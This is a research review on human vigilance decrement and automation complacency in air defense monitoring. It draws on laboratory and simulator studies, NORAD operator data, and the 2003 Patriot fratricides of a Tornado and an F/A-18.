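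A warning of attack raises the probability that a track is hostile. Suppose it rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best c for the same observer drops from 2.30 to 0.73, and hits rise from 21 to 78 percent. But the chance of a false alarm on any one friendly aircraft rises about 180-fold, to 1.3 percent. If the warning is wrong, or the raid is somewhere else, friendly crews face that extra risk with no benefit. Better software has the opposite effect on an operator who checks the computer's labels, because wrong labels become rarer and the operator has more reason to accept each one.

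### How far the experiments are from a real watch

Grier and colleagues estimate that signals usually make up 2 to 5 percent of events in laboratory vigilance tasks, and acknowledge that the share may be lower in real work. Signals were already unusually rare in Mackworth's clock test, at about one movement in 150. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed also fell between 2 and 5 percent, and few were below 1 percent. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a lower rate for breast cancer screening, at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

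Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied even rarer signals by analysing millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, so part of the difference may be lower sensitivity. They were also still finding other items regularly, so the game is better evidence about detecting an unfamiliar type of weapon on a busy day than about keeping watch through months with no threat.

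In the game, each tenfold drop in signal frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. This roughly logarithmic trend can't be extrapolated to an air defense crew, because at low enough frequencies it would predict a detection rate below zero.

FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a slower task, in which people watched simulated surveillance video from several cameras. They missed about 45 percent of threats when two appeared in two hours, and about 25 percent when 25 appeared. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. A strict criterion doesn't explain well why observers would miss something so obvious, so they may have been looking elsewhere or not paying attention.

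Even two threats in two hours would be a busy watch for most air defense crews in peacetime. The true rate is hard to state because it depends on the place, the war and what counts as an event. For example, if a console showed ten tracks an hour around the clock, and one of the year's 87,600 tracks were a real threat, the signal probability would be about 1,750 times lower than the lowest that Baddeley and Colquhoun tested. With equal stakes and a d′ of 3, an operator using the best cut-off would detect that threat about 1 percent of the time. Participants in an experiment can also be fairly sure that a signal will come before the session ends, whereas a crew may finish a deployment without seeing one.

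## Realistic simulations and studies of working operators

Most of the experiments that established the decrement used a single dial, light or row of disks, and brief signals. In 1960 E. Elliott objected that work at a real console was different. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) reports his argument that close simulations of radar and asdic search (asdic was the British name for sonar) had never produced the steep early fall found in laboratories. In those simulations, he said, performance sometimes declined slowly over a two-hour watch, but more often it didn't decline at all.

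The size of the usual fall in detection in the laboratory was uncertain. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, a report for the U.S. Office of Naval Research, Teichner (1972) tried to estimate it from 37 experiments on simple visual signals. Plotted on one graph, the results showed almost no pattern, and sorting them by signal rate, signal probability or event rate didn't help. A clear pattern appeared only when he grouped the experiments by how well observers did at the start. Grouped this way, the results showed detection falling by about 10 percentage points on average, nearly all of it within 35 minutes.

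Results varied widely around that average. When observers initially detected 90 to 99 percent of signals, the curve Teichner drew through the data leveled off near 70 percent. When they initially detected 30 to 39 percent, he found no decline. He then assumed that all the curves had the same shape, which made the steepest one look milder.

The starting levels were also rough. Few experimenters had properly tested their observers beforehand, so Teichner used the best score from the first half-hour. If an experiment reported a score every five minutes, the best of the six was probably inflated by luck, and later scores would look worse even if performance had not changed. If it reported only half-hour averages, the starting score would hide most of the early decline. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far they cancel out.

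Teichner found only two usable sets of data from radar simulations. As Elliott would have expected, neither showed a decline in detection. But in one of them the observers detected only 30 to 39 percent of signals at the start, which would probably concern a commander more than a decrement would.

### An air defense display with signals that waited

The U.S. Air Force paid for a more direct test. Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, summarized nine experiments at the University of Illinois. He thought computers had changed the watchkeeper's job. Wartime operators had watched a single source for faint, brief signals, whereas the newer systems displayed many sources at once, in letters and numbers that stayed on the screen for several seconds or until someone noticed them.

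Adams's main task imitated an air defense display. Aircraft symbols, each marked with the letter G, moved slowly across a round screen 22 inches wide. The signal was a G changing to an F for 20 seconds. In the first experiment, people detected at least 96 percent of the changes in every condition, with no trend over three hours, so he measured how quickly they responded.

People who only had to report the change and the aircraft's number slowed down during the session. Others also had to decide whether the aircraft was above or below the center line and whether its number was odd or even, and they did not slow down. A second experiment, with up to 36 aircraft, gave the same result.

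Adams concluded that making decisions helps keep people alert. Since military monitoring often involves decisions, he thought operators were unlikely to show any decrement. This goes further than his evidence. On another display, the extra mental work of remembering the last number shown at each of four sources did not stop people from slowing down. The decisions that did help were made only when a signal appeared, and signals appeared at least 12 times an hour. A crew that sees no threats has no such decisions to make, unless ordinary tracks also require them.

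In the experiments, people also took longer to notice a change when the aircraft was separated from a cluster of others, and this delay grew during the session. An average response time would not show this difference. A single attacker approaching from an unexpected direction would be separated from other aircraft in the same way.

Repeated watches were less of a problem than Adams had expected. Twelve people did nine three-hour sessions on consecutive days and a tenth after a week's rest. They slowed within sessions but did not get worse from one day to the next. Another twelve, who watched a more crowded screen, became faster over roughly the first seven sessions.

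Across the nine experiments, the average slowing was almost always less than a second and never more than two seconds. Adams judged the decrement "no serious threat to most man-machine systems", but limited the claim to complex displays where signals last for several seconds.

### Mock air traffic radar

Other researchers soon found a much larger effect. As Thackray and colleagues describe, Howell, Johnston and Goldstein (1966) asked people to report whenever a symbol appeared on a grid or disappeared from it. With 32 symbols and 36 signals an hour, the average response time rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes. The slowing disappeared when signals were more frequent.

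Thackray and colleagues, at the FAA's medical institute, used a mock air traffic display to test the effect of a crowded screen. A block of text gave each aircraft's identity, altitude and speed. The signal was an altitude of 999, which stayed on the screen for up to a minute. The researchers described it to participants as a malfunction that the computer had failed to detect.

Thackray, Touchstone and Bailey (1978), in *A Comparison of the Vigilance Performance of Men and Women*, used the same task with people from the general population and found no difference between the sexes. Thackray and Touchstone (1982), in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists*, tested experienced controllers who were working as instructors. The controllers had to detect any altitude outside set limits.

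| Experiment | People | Aircraft on screen | Session | Signals per hour | Signals missed | Response time during the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, first experiment | 24 | 6 | 3 hours | 12 or 60 | 4% at most | Slower, except when people made decisions |
| Adams, second experiment | 60 | 6 or 36 | 3 hours | 12 | Very few | Slower by about 1 second, except when people made decisions |
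| Thackray and colleagues, 1977 | 48 | 4, 8 or 16 | 2 hours | 20 | 1 of 1,920 | Slower only with 16 aircraft |
| Thackray and colleagues, 1978 | 52 | 16 | 2 hours | 20 | 3 of 2,080 | Slower |
| Thackray and Touchstone, 1982 | 16 controllers | 16 | 2 hours | 20 | 2 of 640 | Slower in the last half-hour |

In the 1977 experiment, the slowing with 16 aircraft came mainly from a few very late responses. Each person's slowest response averaged 17 seconds in the first half-hour and 23 seconds in the last, while the fastest responses did not change reliably. Thackray and colleagues took this as a sign that attention was lapsing more often. Partial eye closures also became more common, but they lasted only 2.4 seconds on average, too short to explain most of the delay. In the larger 1978 group, even the fastest responses slowed, so lapses may not fully explain the slowing.

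Adams found very little slowing with 36 aircraft, while the FAA researchers found more with only 16. The reason is still unclear, and Thackray and colleagues had no ready explanation. The amount of reading may account for the difference. Adams's observers looked for an F among Gs, whereas the FAA's had to check a number inside a block of eleven characters. Howell's observers had to remember what had been on the grid.

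The participants' own impressions would have given little warning of a decline in performance. After two hours, people in the 1977 experiment considered themselves reasonably attentive and the task only slightly monotonous, and those with 16 aircraft gave much the same ratings as everyone else. Maille and colleagues argue that supervisory work needs more sensitive measures, such as heart or brain activity, because alertness can vary without affecting performance. In the FAA experiment, however, only one group slowed down, although heart rate, skin conductance and body movement changed by similar amounts in all three groups.

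The controllers answered faster than a comparison group of 16 college students and missed fewer signals, but both groups slowed by a similar amount after 90 minutes. Experience or motivation seems to have improved the controllers' overall performance without preventing the decline. The students came from an earlier experiment and were younger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of age or pride in the job. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that 90 minutes might be the longest that people can keep their attention steady on a task like this, three times the limit usually drawn from the clock test.

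### The same inattention, scored two ways

Signal duration may partly explain why operators missed signals in the laboratory but responded slowly in the simulations. Suppose an operator checks each aircraft every 10 seconds at the start of a watch and every 20 seconds at the end, and always recognizes a signal when looking at it. If signals last a minute, the operator finds all of them, and the average delay rises from 5 to 10 seconds. If they last 5 seconds, the operator finds 50 percent at the start and 25 percent at the end. The same change in how often the operator checks would therefore appear as a slight slowing in an experiment with long signals and as a drop in detection in one with short signals.

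Data from a 1963 experiment by C. H. Baker, which Teichner replotted, support this. Observers watched a sweeping clock hand to detect brief pauses. Detection held up fairly well when the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds but fell steeply when they were shorter. Gawron likewise associates the steepest declines with short, faint, rare and simple signals.

Adams's detection rates were therefore near perfect partly because each signal stayed on the screen for 20 seconds. The rates show that people kept looking, but not that they looked as often in the third hour as in the first, and the slower responses suggest that some looked less often.

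Sonar operators often have to detect signals that soon disappear. W. P. Colquhoun reported declines over time in several studies of sonar monitoring between 1967 and 1977, despite Elliott's earlier claim about asdic. In another series of sonar experiments, people listened through headsets for a tone that grew louder for a fifth of a second. Those who listened to several simulated outputs at once detected far fewer of these signals than those who listened to one. This was a loss in the overall level of detection, which does not depend on a decline over time.

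An air defense crew may face both lasting and brief signals. A wrong label usually stays on the screen, but a low-flying missile that appears on radar shortly before impact is more like Baker's brief pauses, because detecting it late can be as bad as missing it.

### Operators doing their own jobs

There is much less evidence from working operators. *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau and colleagues, 1995) is the study closest to an air defense watch. NORAD is the joint air defense command of the United States and Canada, and its operators at North Bay, Ontario, had to identify every aircraft entering Canadian airspace. They first had to spot each aircraft on a console from radar or transponder data.

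Pigeau and colleagues found that a decrement could occur in this work, especially on the midnight shift, although it was weaker than in laboratory studies. Response times also varied with the area an operator covered, so a crew could seem less attentive than another only because its sector was harder.

These were trained people doing a real job, so student boredom is an unlikely explanation for the result. The midnight finding is harder to interpret because sleepiness may have contributed to it. A commander would have to deal with the problem whatever its cause, but a better sleep schedule might help that shift more than a rule about the length of watches.

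Pigeau and colleagues timed the operators on ordinary aircraft, though, and responses to rare hostile ones could be slower.

Accident investigations deal with rare and serious failures. Gawron cites Earl Wiener, who in 1980 attributed midair collisions partly to poor vigilance by both the pilot and the controller. Such cases are a reason not to assume that a second person will catch what the first one missed. They can't show how often this happens or whether it becomes more likely late in a watch, because investigators examine only the flights that collided.

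### Hancock's objection

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, questioned whether the decrement is a fact about human attention. He asked how far psychologists create the processes they identify in their laboratories, and called such products "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. On his account, detection falls because people are forced to keep monitoring. He considered it misleading to treat this fall as a loss of capacity and preferred to describe it as an increase in "invigilant" behavior. Hancock added that vigilance may be one example of a wider tendency to create new psychological phenomena as people encounter new technology.

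Some of the simulations fit this view. People did better when they had a decision to make and when signals stayed visible, which gave them some freedom over when to look. This view also resembles Kurzban's theory that people withdraw effort from dull tasks.

Hancock's argument concerns why detection falls, so evidence that it also falls outside the laboratory doesn't settle the matter. Detection appeared to decline among crews hunting real submarines, judging by Coastal Command's contact records, and it declined among NORAD's operators at their own consoles. But Hancock could answer that the air force and NORAD had imposed the monitoring just as an experimenter would. Fraulini and colleagues, in their dispute with Thomson and colleagues, call the decrement the most pervasive finding in vigilance research, but its pervasiveness doesn't establish its cause.

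If Hancock is right that the decline comes from imposed monitoring, air defense operators are still at risk, because their orders require them to watch the screen. But redesigning the job should help more than finding people who concentrate better. A fair test would give two groups the same display and signals, and let only one group choose when to watch. The controllers' experiment did not do this, because everyone had to watch for two hours. Half of the controllers corrected the altitudes themselves, and half stood by in case the computer failed to. With eight people in each group, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

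### Too few threats to measure a decline

A study of real threats would need an impractical amount of data. If a crew's detection rate fell from 90 percent in the first half-hour of a watch to 80 percent in the last, researchers would need about 200 threats in each half-hour to have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At one threat a month, collecting 400 from a single console would take more than 33 years, even if every threat came in the first or last half-hour. A field study that finds no decline in detection may therefore have had too few threats to reveal one.

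Researchers can insert artificial signals when real ones are too rare to measure performance, but this changes the job. The slowing Howell found disappeared when signals became more frequent, so adding enough signals to measure a decline could also prevent it.

People who know they are being observed may also behave differently. The FAA's participants sat in view of a one-way mirror, and the researchers took away their watches so that they couldn't see how much time remained. Being observed might keep people alert for longer than they would be alone at three in the morning. But volunteers may care less than operators would, because they have no aircraft or city to protect. Nobody knows whether this outweighs the effect of being observed.

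### How large the decline is

For brief signals on simple displays, Teichner's average loss of 10 percentage points is a reasonable starting estimate, though observers who begin near 100 percent can lose 20 points or more. When symbols stay on the screen, people who receive at least 12 signals an hour detect nearly all of them for two or three hours. Their responses may slow by less than a second on an easy display, or by 14 seconds on a crowded one that also tests memory.

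Whether a delay of this size matters depends on the threat. The slowest responses in the FAA's 1977 session averaged 17 seconds at the start and 23 at the end. A missile flying at 2,000 miles an hour covers about nine miles in 17 seconds and nearly thirteen in 23. In Howell's hardest condition, the longest delays grew from 24 to 46 seconds, which would let the same missile travel another twelve miles. Adams could reasonably call a one-second slowing trivial, but an operator in automatic mode who has 30 seconds to veto a mistaken engagement would be too late if he took 46.

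The simulations by Adams, Howell and the FAA lasted three hours at most, and NORAD's operators had ordinary aircraft to find. None of these studies involved baggage screeners or drone crews, whose work combines clear images with long waits. They also don't provide an estimate for the operator of most concern in air defense, who has watched for weeks without a threat and then has less than a minute to notice one.

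## Experiments on people monitoring automation

An operator who supervises an automated system spends much of the watch looking for the system's mistakes, which become rarer as the software improves. Suppose 96 faults occur every hour. If the system catches 87.5 percent of them, the operator has 12 an hour left to find. At 99 percent, about one an hour is left, and at 99.9 percent about one every ten hours, so most watches would contain no signal. People are reluctant to report signals that rare, even at the start of a watch.

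Operators can also judge software by how often it has been right, which they cannot do with a radar echo. Automation complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, including evidence that the output is wrong. Neither requires a long watch, so a crew could check too little throughout a shift without showing a vigilance decrement.

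In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber et al. (2019) contrast two views of the decrement. Hancock attributes it to the design of laboratory tasks. Warm and his colleagues predicted that automation would make a decrement more likely, however good the display was, because it turns the operator from a controller into a monitor.

### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a computer flight simulation in two experiments. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand for four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They detected the routine's failures much less often when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

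*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the U.S. Navy, describes what is probably the first of these experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. The automation monitored four meters with moving pointers. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer shifted from its normal position. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the meter in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the key for that meter.

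In the constant condition, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults every ten minutes for half the participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half, leaving each person two or seven to catch. In the variable condition, the automation alternated between these two levels. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

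The two conditions did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, people with variable automation caught more of the faults that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant condition stayed low.

The rarity of faults does not explain the difference, because people in both conditions had an average of 4.5 faults to catch per block. Within the constant condition, people with seven faults to catch did no better than those with two. That comparison is less reliable because each group probably had only six people.

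Both conditions had the same instructions, so the instructions do not explain why one group neglected the meters more than the other. People with variable automation caught more faults with no measurable loss in steering or fuel management. The others could apparently have checked the meters more often with little harm to those tasks, so "complacency" is a fairer description than it would be if they had been sensibly saving their effort for more important work.

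The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, so everyone had to find all 16 faults per block themselves. People who had worked with constant automation improved but did not catch up with those in the variable condition. Some of the remaining gap may reflect practice, because the variable group had already found more faults.

To keep a crew alert, a designer can vary whether the crew or the engagement software does a task, rather than make the software less reliable, which nobody would do. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* that reallocating tasks between person and machine improved monitoring.

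### Complacency and time on watch

Growing trust in a system can reduce detection of its mistakes just as declining attention does. A rest break should show which is responsible, because it restores attention but does not erase what a person has learned about the system. The table gives invented detection rates for three operators looking for a system's mistakes.

| What affects the operator | First half-hour | Last half-hour | First half-hour after a rest |
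|---|---|---|---|
| Attention declines during the watch | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Trust grows as the machine keeps being right | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Trust was already high before the watch | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An experiment with one unbroken session cannot show whether operators are losing attention as the session goes on or have learned not to watch the meters. The Navy experiment had four separate sessions, and people with constant automation were already behind in the first ten minutes of the second, third and fourth. If they had only been losing attention during each session, the gap should have closed at the start of the next. They had more likely learned not to watch the meters.

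The experiment provides little evidence about the size of any decrement. Everyone worked for the same length of time, so a decline that affected both conditions equally would not change the difference between them. The gap also grew partly because people with variable automation improved.

Complacency seems to depend on having other tasks to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that when people had only the meters to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Mackworth's observers also had only one task, yet their detection declined, perhaps because their signals were shorter than these faults, which lasted ten seconds. Complacency may therefore be a greater danger during a raid, when an operator has radio calls and several tracks to deal with, than on a quiet watch.

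Before the automation shut down, each person in the Navy experiment had to find between 20 and 70 faults that it had missed. Working operators would rarely see so many reminders that their system can fail. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) instead studied how well people detected a single automation failure early or late in a session. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested whether people would detect a single failure, over three sessions.

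A single failure is more realistic, but it gives researchers only one result per person, either a detection or a miss. If the detection rate were 80 percent for early failures and 50 percent for late ones, they would need nearly 40 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. A smaller decline would require many more. Repeating the test on the same people doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who has noticed one failure has a reason to watch for the next.

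Later researchers cite Molloy and Parasuraman for the view that supervising automation produces a decrement because the operator has to keep watching for rare, unpredictable failures. Other experiments have found decrements in tasks based on cyber intrusion detection, semi-automated trains and industrial process control. These results support Warm's prediction across several kinds of work, but they do not rule out Hancock's explanation, because the operator was required to monitor in all of them.

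### When the aid is silent or wrong

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two errors that an automated aid can cause. An omission error is failing to notice a problem that the aid has not detected. A commission error is following the aid's advice without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong. At an air defense console, overlooking a threat that the software has classified as harmless would be an omission error, and approving an attack on a mislabeled airliner would be a commission error.

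Skitka, who developed this research with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. The students kept a symbol aligned with a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. They did eight flights of just over eight minutes each, with a break halfway through. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

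The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and wrong advice for another six.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with correct advice from the aid | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| 6 events with no prompt from the aid | 59% noticed | 97% noticed |
| 6 events with wrong advice from the aid | 65% followed the advice | Not applicable |
| All 100 events | 89% correct | 84% correct |

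Students without the aid noticed 97 percent of the six events that it would have missed, so these events were not hard to see. Students with the aid missed about two in five. Skitka's scoring was somewhat generous, because she counted any response to these events as noticing them, even a wrong one. But she scored both groups the same way, so the difference between them still shows the effect of having the aid.

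Commission errors were even more common. On average, students followed almost four of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it had alerted them to about 81 percent of events when the true figure was 94 percent. A crew could therefore sincerely describe its software as unreliable and still act on its labels without checking them.

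The aid still improved the students' overall score. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about six fewer on the other 12. This is a net benefit if every error is equally serious, but if errors on those 12 events mattered twice as much as the rest, the aid would have done slightly more harm than good. An average score can therefore be misleading in air defense, where shooting down an airliner is far worse than many smaller mistakes.

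Commission errors have at least two possible explanations. A student may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen that it contradicted the aid and believed the aid anyway. Displaying the contradictory evidence more prominently should help in the first case but might do nothing in the second. An operator who approves an attack on an airliner could likewise have skipped the altitude reading, or read it and dismissed it.

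Hawley and colleagues describe two other problems with supervisory control that could produce similar errors. Operators may lose track of the wider situation, or their skills may decay because the machine normally does the work. Someone who no longer knows how an attacking aircraft usually flies could check every reading carefully and still accept a wrong label.

Another experiment compared two ways a diagnostic aid can fail. People took longer to diagnose problems and became somewhat less accurate when the aid stopped working, but their accuracy fell much further when it gave wrong advice. People know they have to find the answer themselves when an aid stops working, but they may never question wrong advice.

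A second person does not reliably prevent these errors. In related experiments with students and professional pilots, automation bias persisted in two-person crews despite improved displays and explicit training to verify the automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This last conclusion seems too strong for omission errors, because training about the bias itself reduced them among the students in the related experiments.

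None of these comparisons measures a vigilance decrement. Skitka's figures combine all eight flights, so they show that having an aid changed people's behavior but not whether the change grew during the session. The longest stretch without a break was about 33 minutes, and the aid failed about 11 times an hour.

### Long missions with several drones

Drone supervision is closer to a long air defense watch because little may happen for hours. Wohleber et al. write that military drone missions are often monotonous and leave operators tired, bored and easily distracted. They also cite a 2005 experiment in which Gunn, Warm and colleagues found a vigilance decrement in a drone task.

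In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues ran a four-hour simulation in which one person supervised several vehicles. Participants had to provide input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, or about 8 to 24 times per session. They were distracted almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the task over time.

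However, participants generally responded faster. Practice could have made up for the loss of attention, or they may have learned when they were likely to be needed and looked away in between. In either case, attention declined without the slowing found in the FAA's air traffic simulations.

In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis from the same MIT research group, Hart (2010) similarly concluded that very low workload did not necessarily harm performance on a mission to search for, track and destroy targets. Less vigilant people did worse overall, but distraction was not always damaging if people managed it well, as the second-best performer did. The thesis and the article probably report the same experiment, so their agreement should not count as a replication.

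Operators can manage distraction more easily when they know roughly when the system will need attention. For example, they can look away for ten minutes and return in time for a routine prompt. When the software mislabels an aircraft, however, it issues no prompt because it has not detected the error. A drone operator who responds quickly to every prompt may therefore be no better than anyone else at catching the software's mistakes.

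Distraction also affects trained crews with an obvious reason to pay attention. In 2009 the crew of Northwest flight 188 flew 150 miles past the Minneapolis-St. Paul airport. A single case cannot show how common such lapses are, but it suggests that the low stakes of an experiment may not fully explain the distraction in Cummings's simulation.

### Failures without a warning

In most experiments, the machine fails much more often than any military would accept from a weapon. Even the more reliable automation in the Navy experiment missed 12 faults an hour. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still be a problem if a system were between 99 and 100 percent reliable. Their results do not establish this, because people were no worse at detecting failures when the automation was 87.5 percent reliable than when it was 56.25 percent reliable. However, much rarer failures would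 give people less reason to keep checking.

Participants also knew they were in an experiment, as in the FAA's simulations. Both the Navy team and Skitka had told them that the automation would sometimes be wrong, and this warning probably made them check it more.

In another experiment in the Navy report, twenty-four young adults worked on the same three flight tasks. For most of them, the computer took over one of the tasks for ten minutes at a time. The automation occasionally performed slightly badly, letting the target drift, reacting late to a meter or switching off a pump too slowly. To make participants less likely to hunt for these faults, the researchers asked them to report faults only after some blocks.

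People reported 50 percent of the faults in steering, 40 percent in meter monitoring and 25 percent in fuel management. Some may have noticed a fault and forgotten it before anyone asked, so these figures could underestimate detection. The low rate for fuel management still suggests that gradual faults in a complicated process are easy to miss. An air defense operator faces a similar problem when software keeps producing plausible tracks while its classifications become less accurate.

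In 2026 Tan and colleagues studied subtle "silent failures" of this kind, varying the severity of the failure, the system's initial reliability and the type of error. They examined whether and when people noticed the failures, and whether their judgments were accurate. But the time a person takes to notice a failure is different from time on watch. To measure a vigilance decrement, researchers would have to introduce the same failure early in a long session for some people and late for others, and see whether the late group took longer to notice it.

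## What the Army found in Patriot units after 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews encountered software that gave wrong answers without warning, a kind of failure that experimenters introduce on purpose. American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The general in charge of the Army's air defense center thought the crews had lacked vigilance and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. The inquiry was called the Patriot Vigilance project after his explanation, but the name does not establish that the crews failed in the same way as Mackworth's observers.

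### The Tornado

A Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, as the aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Americans had wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's transmissions. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly toward them, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

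The software had compared the track's speed, altitude and angle of descent with criteria broad enough to cover missiles from around the world, and an aircraft returning to base apparently met them. The Patriot crew also queried the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe), a transponder that answers a coded signal. The transponder had probably lost power, according to FlightGlobal's (2004) report on the British inquiry, although the Tornado's crew thought it was working.

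U.S. Central Command blamed the transponder for the incident and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British inquiry also criticized the classification criteria, the firing doctrine and the crew's training. The British findings are more useful for understanding the operators, because a dead transponder explains why the aircraft did not identify itself but not why the crew accepted its classification as a missile.

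FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" and connects this with the battery's communications equipment. In air defense, a unit is autonomous when it fights without contact with its headquarters, whether a person or the computer decides to fire. Central Command's statement that the crew fired suggests that a person made that decision. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) implies that Patriot units were generally using automatic mode at the time, but does not give this battery's mode. Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the later inquiry, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

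Accounts also differ on how much time the operator had. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds for the decision. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting systems to the people who use them.) Both could be right if the ten seconds cover only the final decision, and the three minutes also include the interceptor's flight and the time the track had spent on the screen. An operator with three minutes could ask another unit about a doubtful track if the radio worked, but one with ten seconds would have almost no time to do more than accept or reject the classification.

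### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears its target's expected position. With no missile there, the seeker detected the F/A-18.

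In his earlier reports, Hawley wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his fuller 2017 account, the track did not come from the aircraft, which was simply in the wrong place. The difference affects what an attentive operator could have done. An operator who suspects that an aircraft has been misclassified can check its height and speed, but under the 2017 account the operator would have had to doubt that the track represented anything.

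An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after the launch, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the director had followed his training and what was then believed about the system's reliability. Hawley also doubted that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

### Two engagements in eleven

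American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the war. Nine were successful and against ballistic missiles. The other two were the fratricides, and two out of 11 gives the often-repeated figure of 18 percent. In 2017 Hawley called all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", but this can't be right if the crew that fired on the Tornado took it for an anti-radiation missile.

The 18 percent is the share of firings that were mistakes. A false-alarm rate would instead divide those mistakes by the number of friendly aircraft the crews and their computers judged. If friendly aircraft had made 20,000 flights past Patriot radars, for example, that rate would be 0.01 percent. The 18 percent also leaves out any threat that nobody engaged, so it doesn't measure misses.

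Two fratricides in eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent, and it assumes that the engagements were independent. They were not, because the standby procedure that commanders adopted after the first fratricide helped cause the second. Two fratricides in a few weeks were still reason enough to investigate, whatever the rate.

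### General Vane's question

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, Texas, sent an email asking how to establish vigilance at the proper time. He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He complained of a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed, and too much trust in the system. Hawley's 2007 report quotes the last complaint as "absolute trust in automation", but his 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone*, has "unwarranted trust in automation". Only the first of the three complaints is obviously connected with time on watch.

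The researchers spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and observing Patriot training and operations. They briefed Vane that October. He wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached a point where the two incidents were almost inevitable, and had not asked for another reconstruction of them. The team traced a chain of causes from design decisions, through training and staffing, to the operators at the console.Nobody can calculate a detection rate from interviews and documents, although they can show what instructors taught and what commanders rewarded.

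The project's first publication, *The Human Side of Automation*, introduced the research on automation rather than reporting these findings. Hawley wrote the original version in 1992 and issued it with colleagues in 2005. The half-hour limit on attention that it cites comes from that research, not from Patriot crews. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

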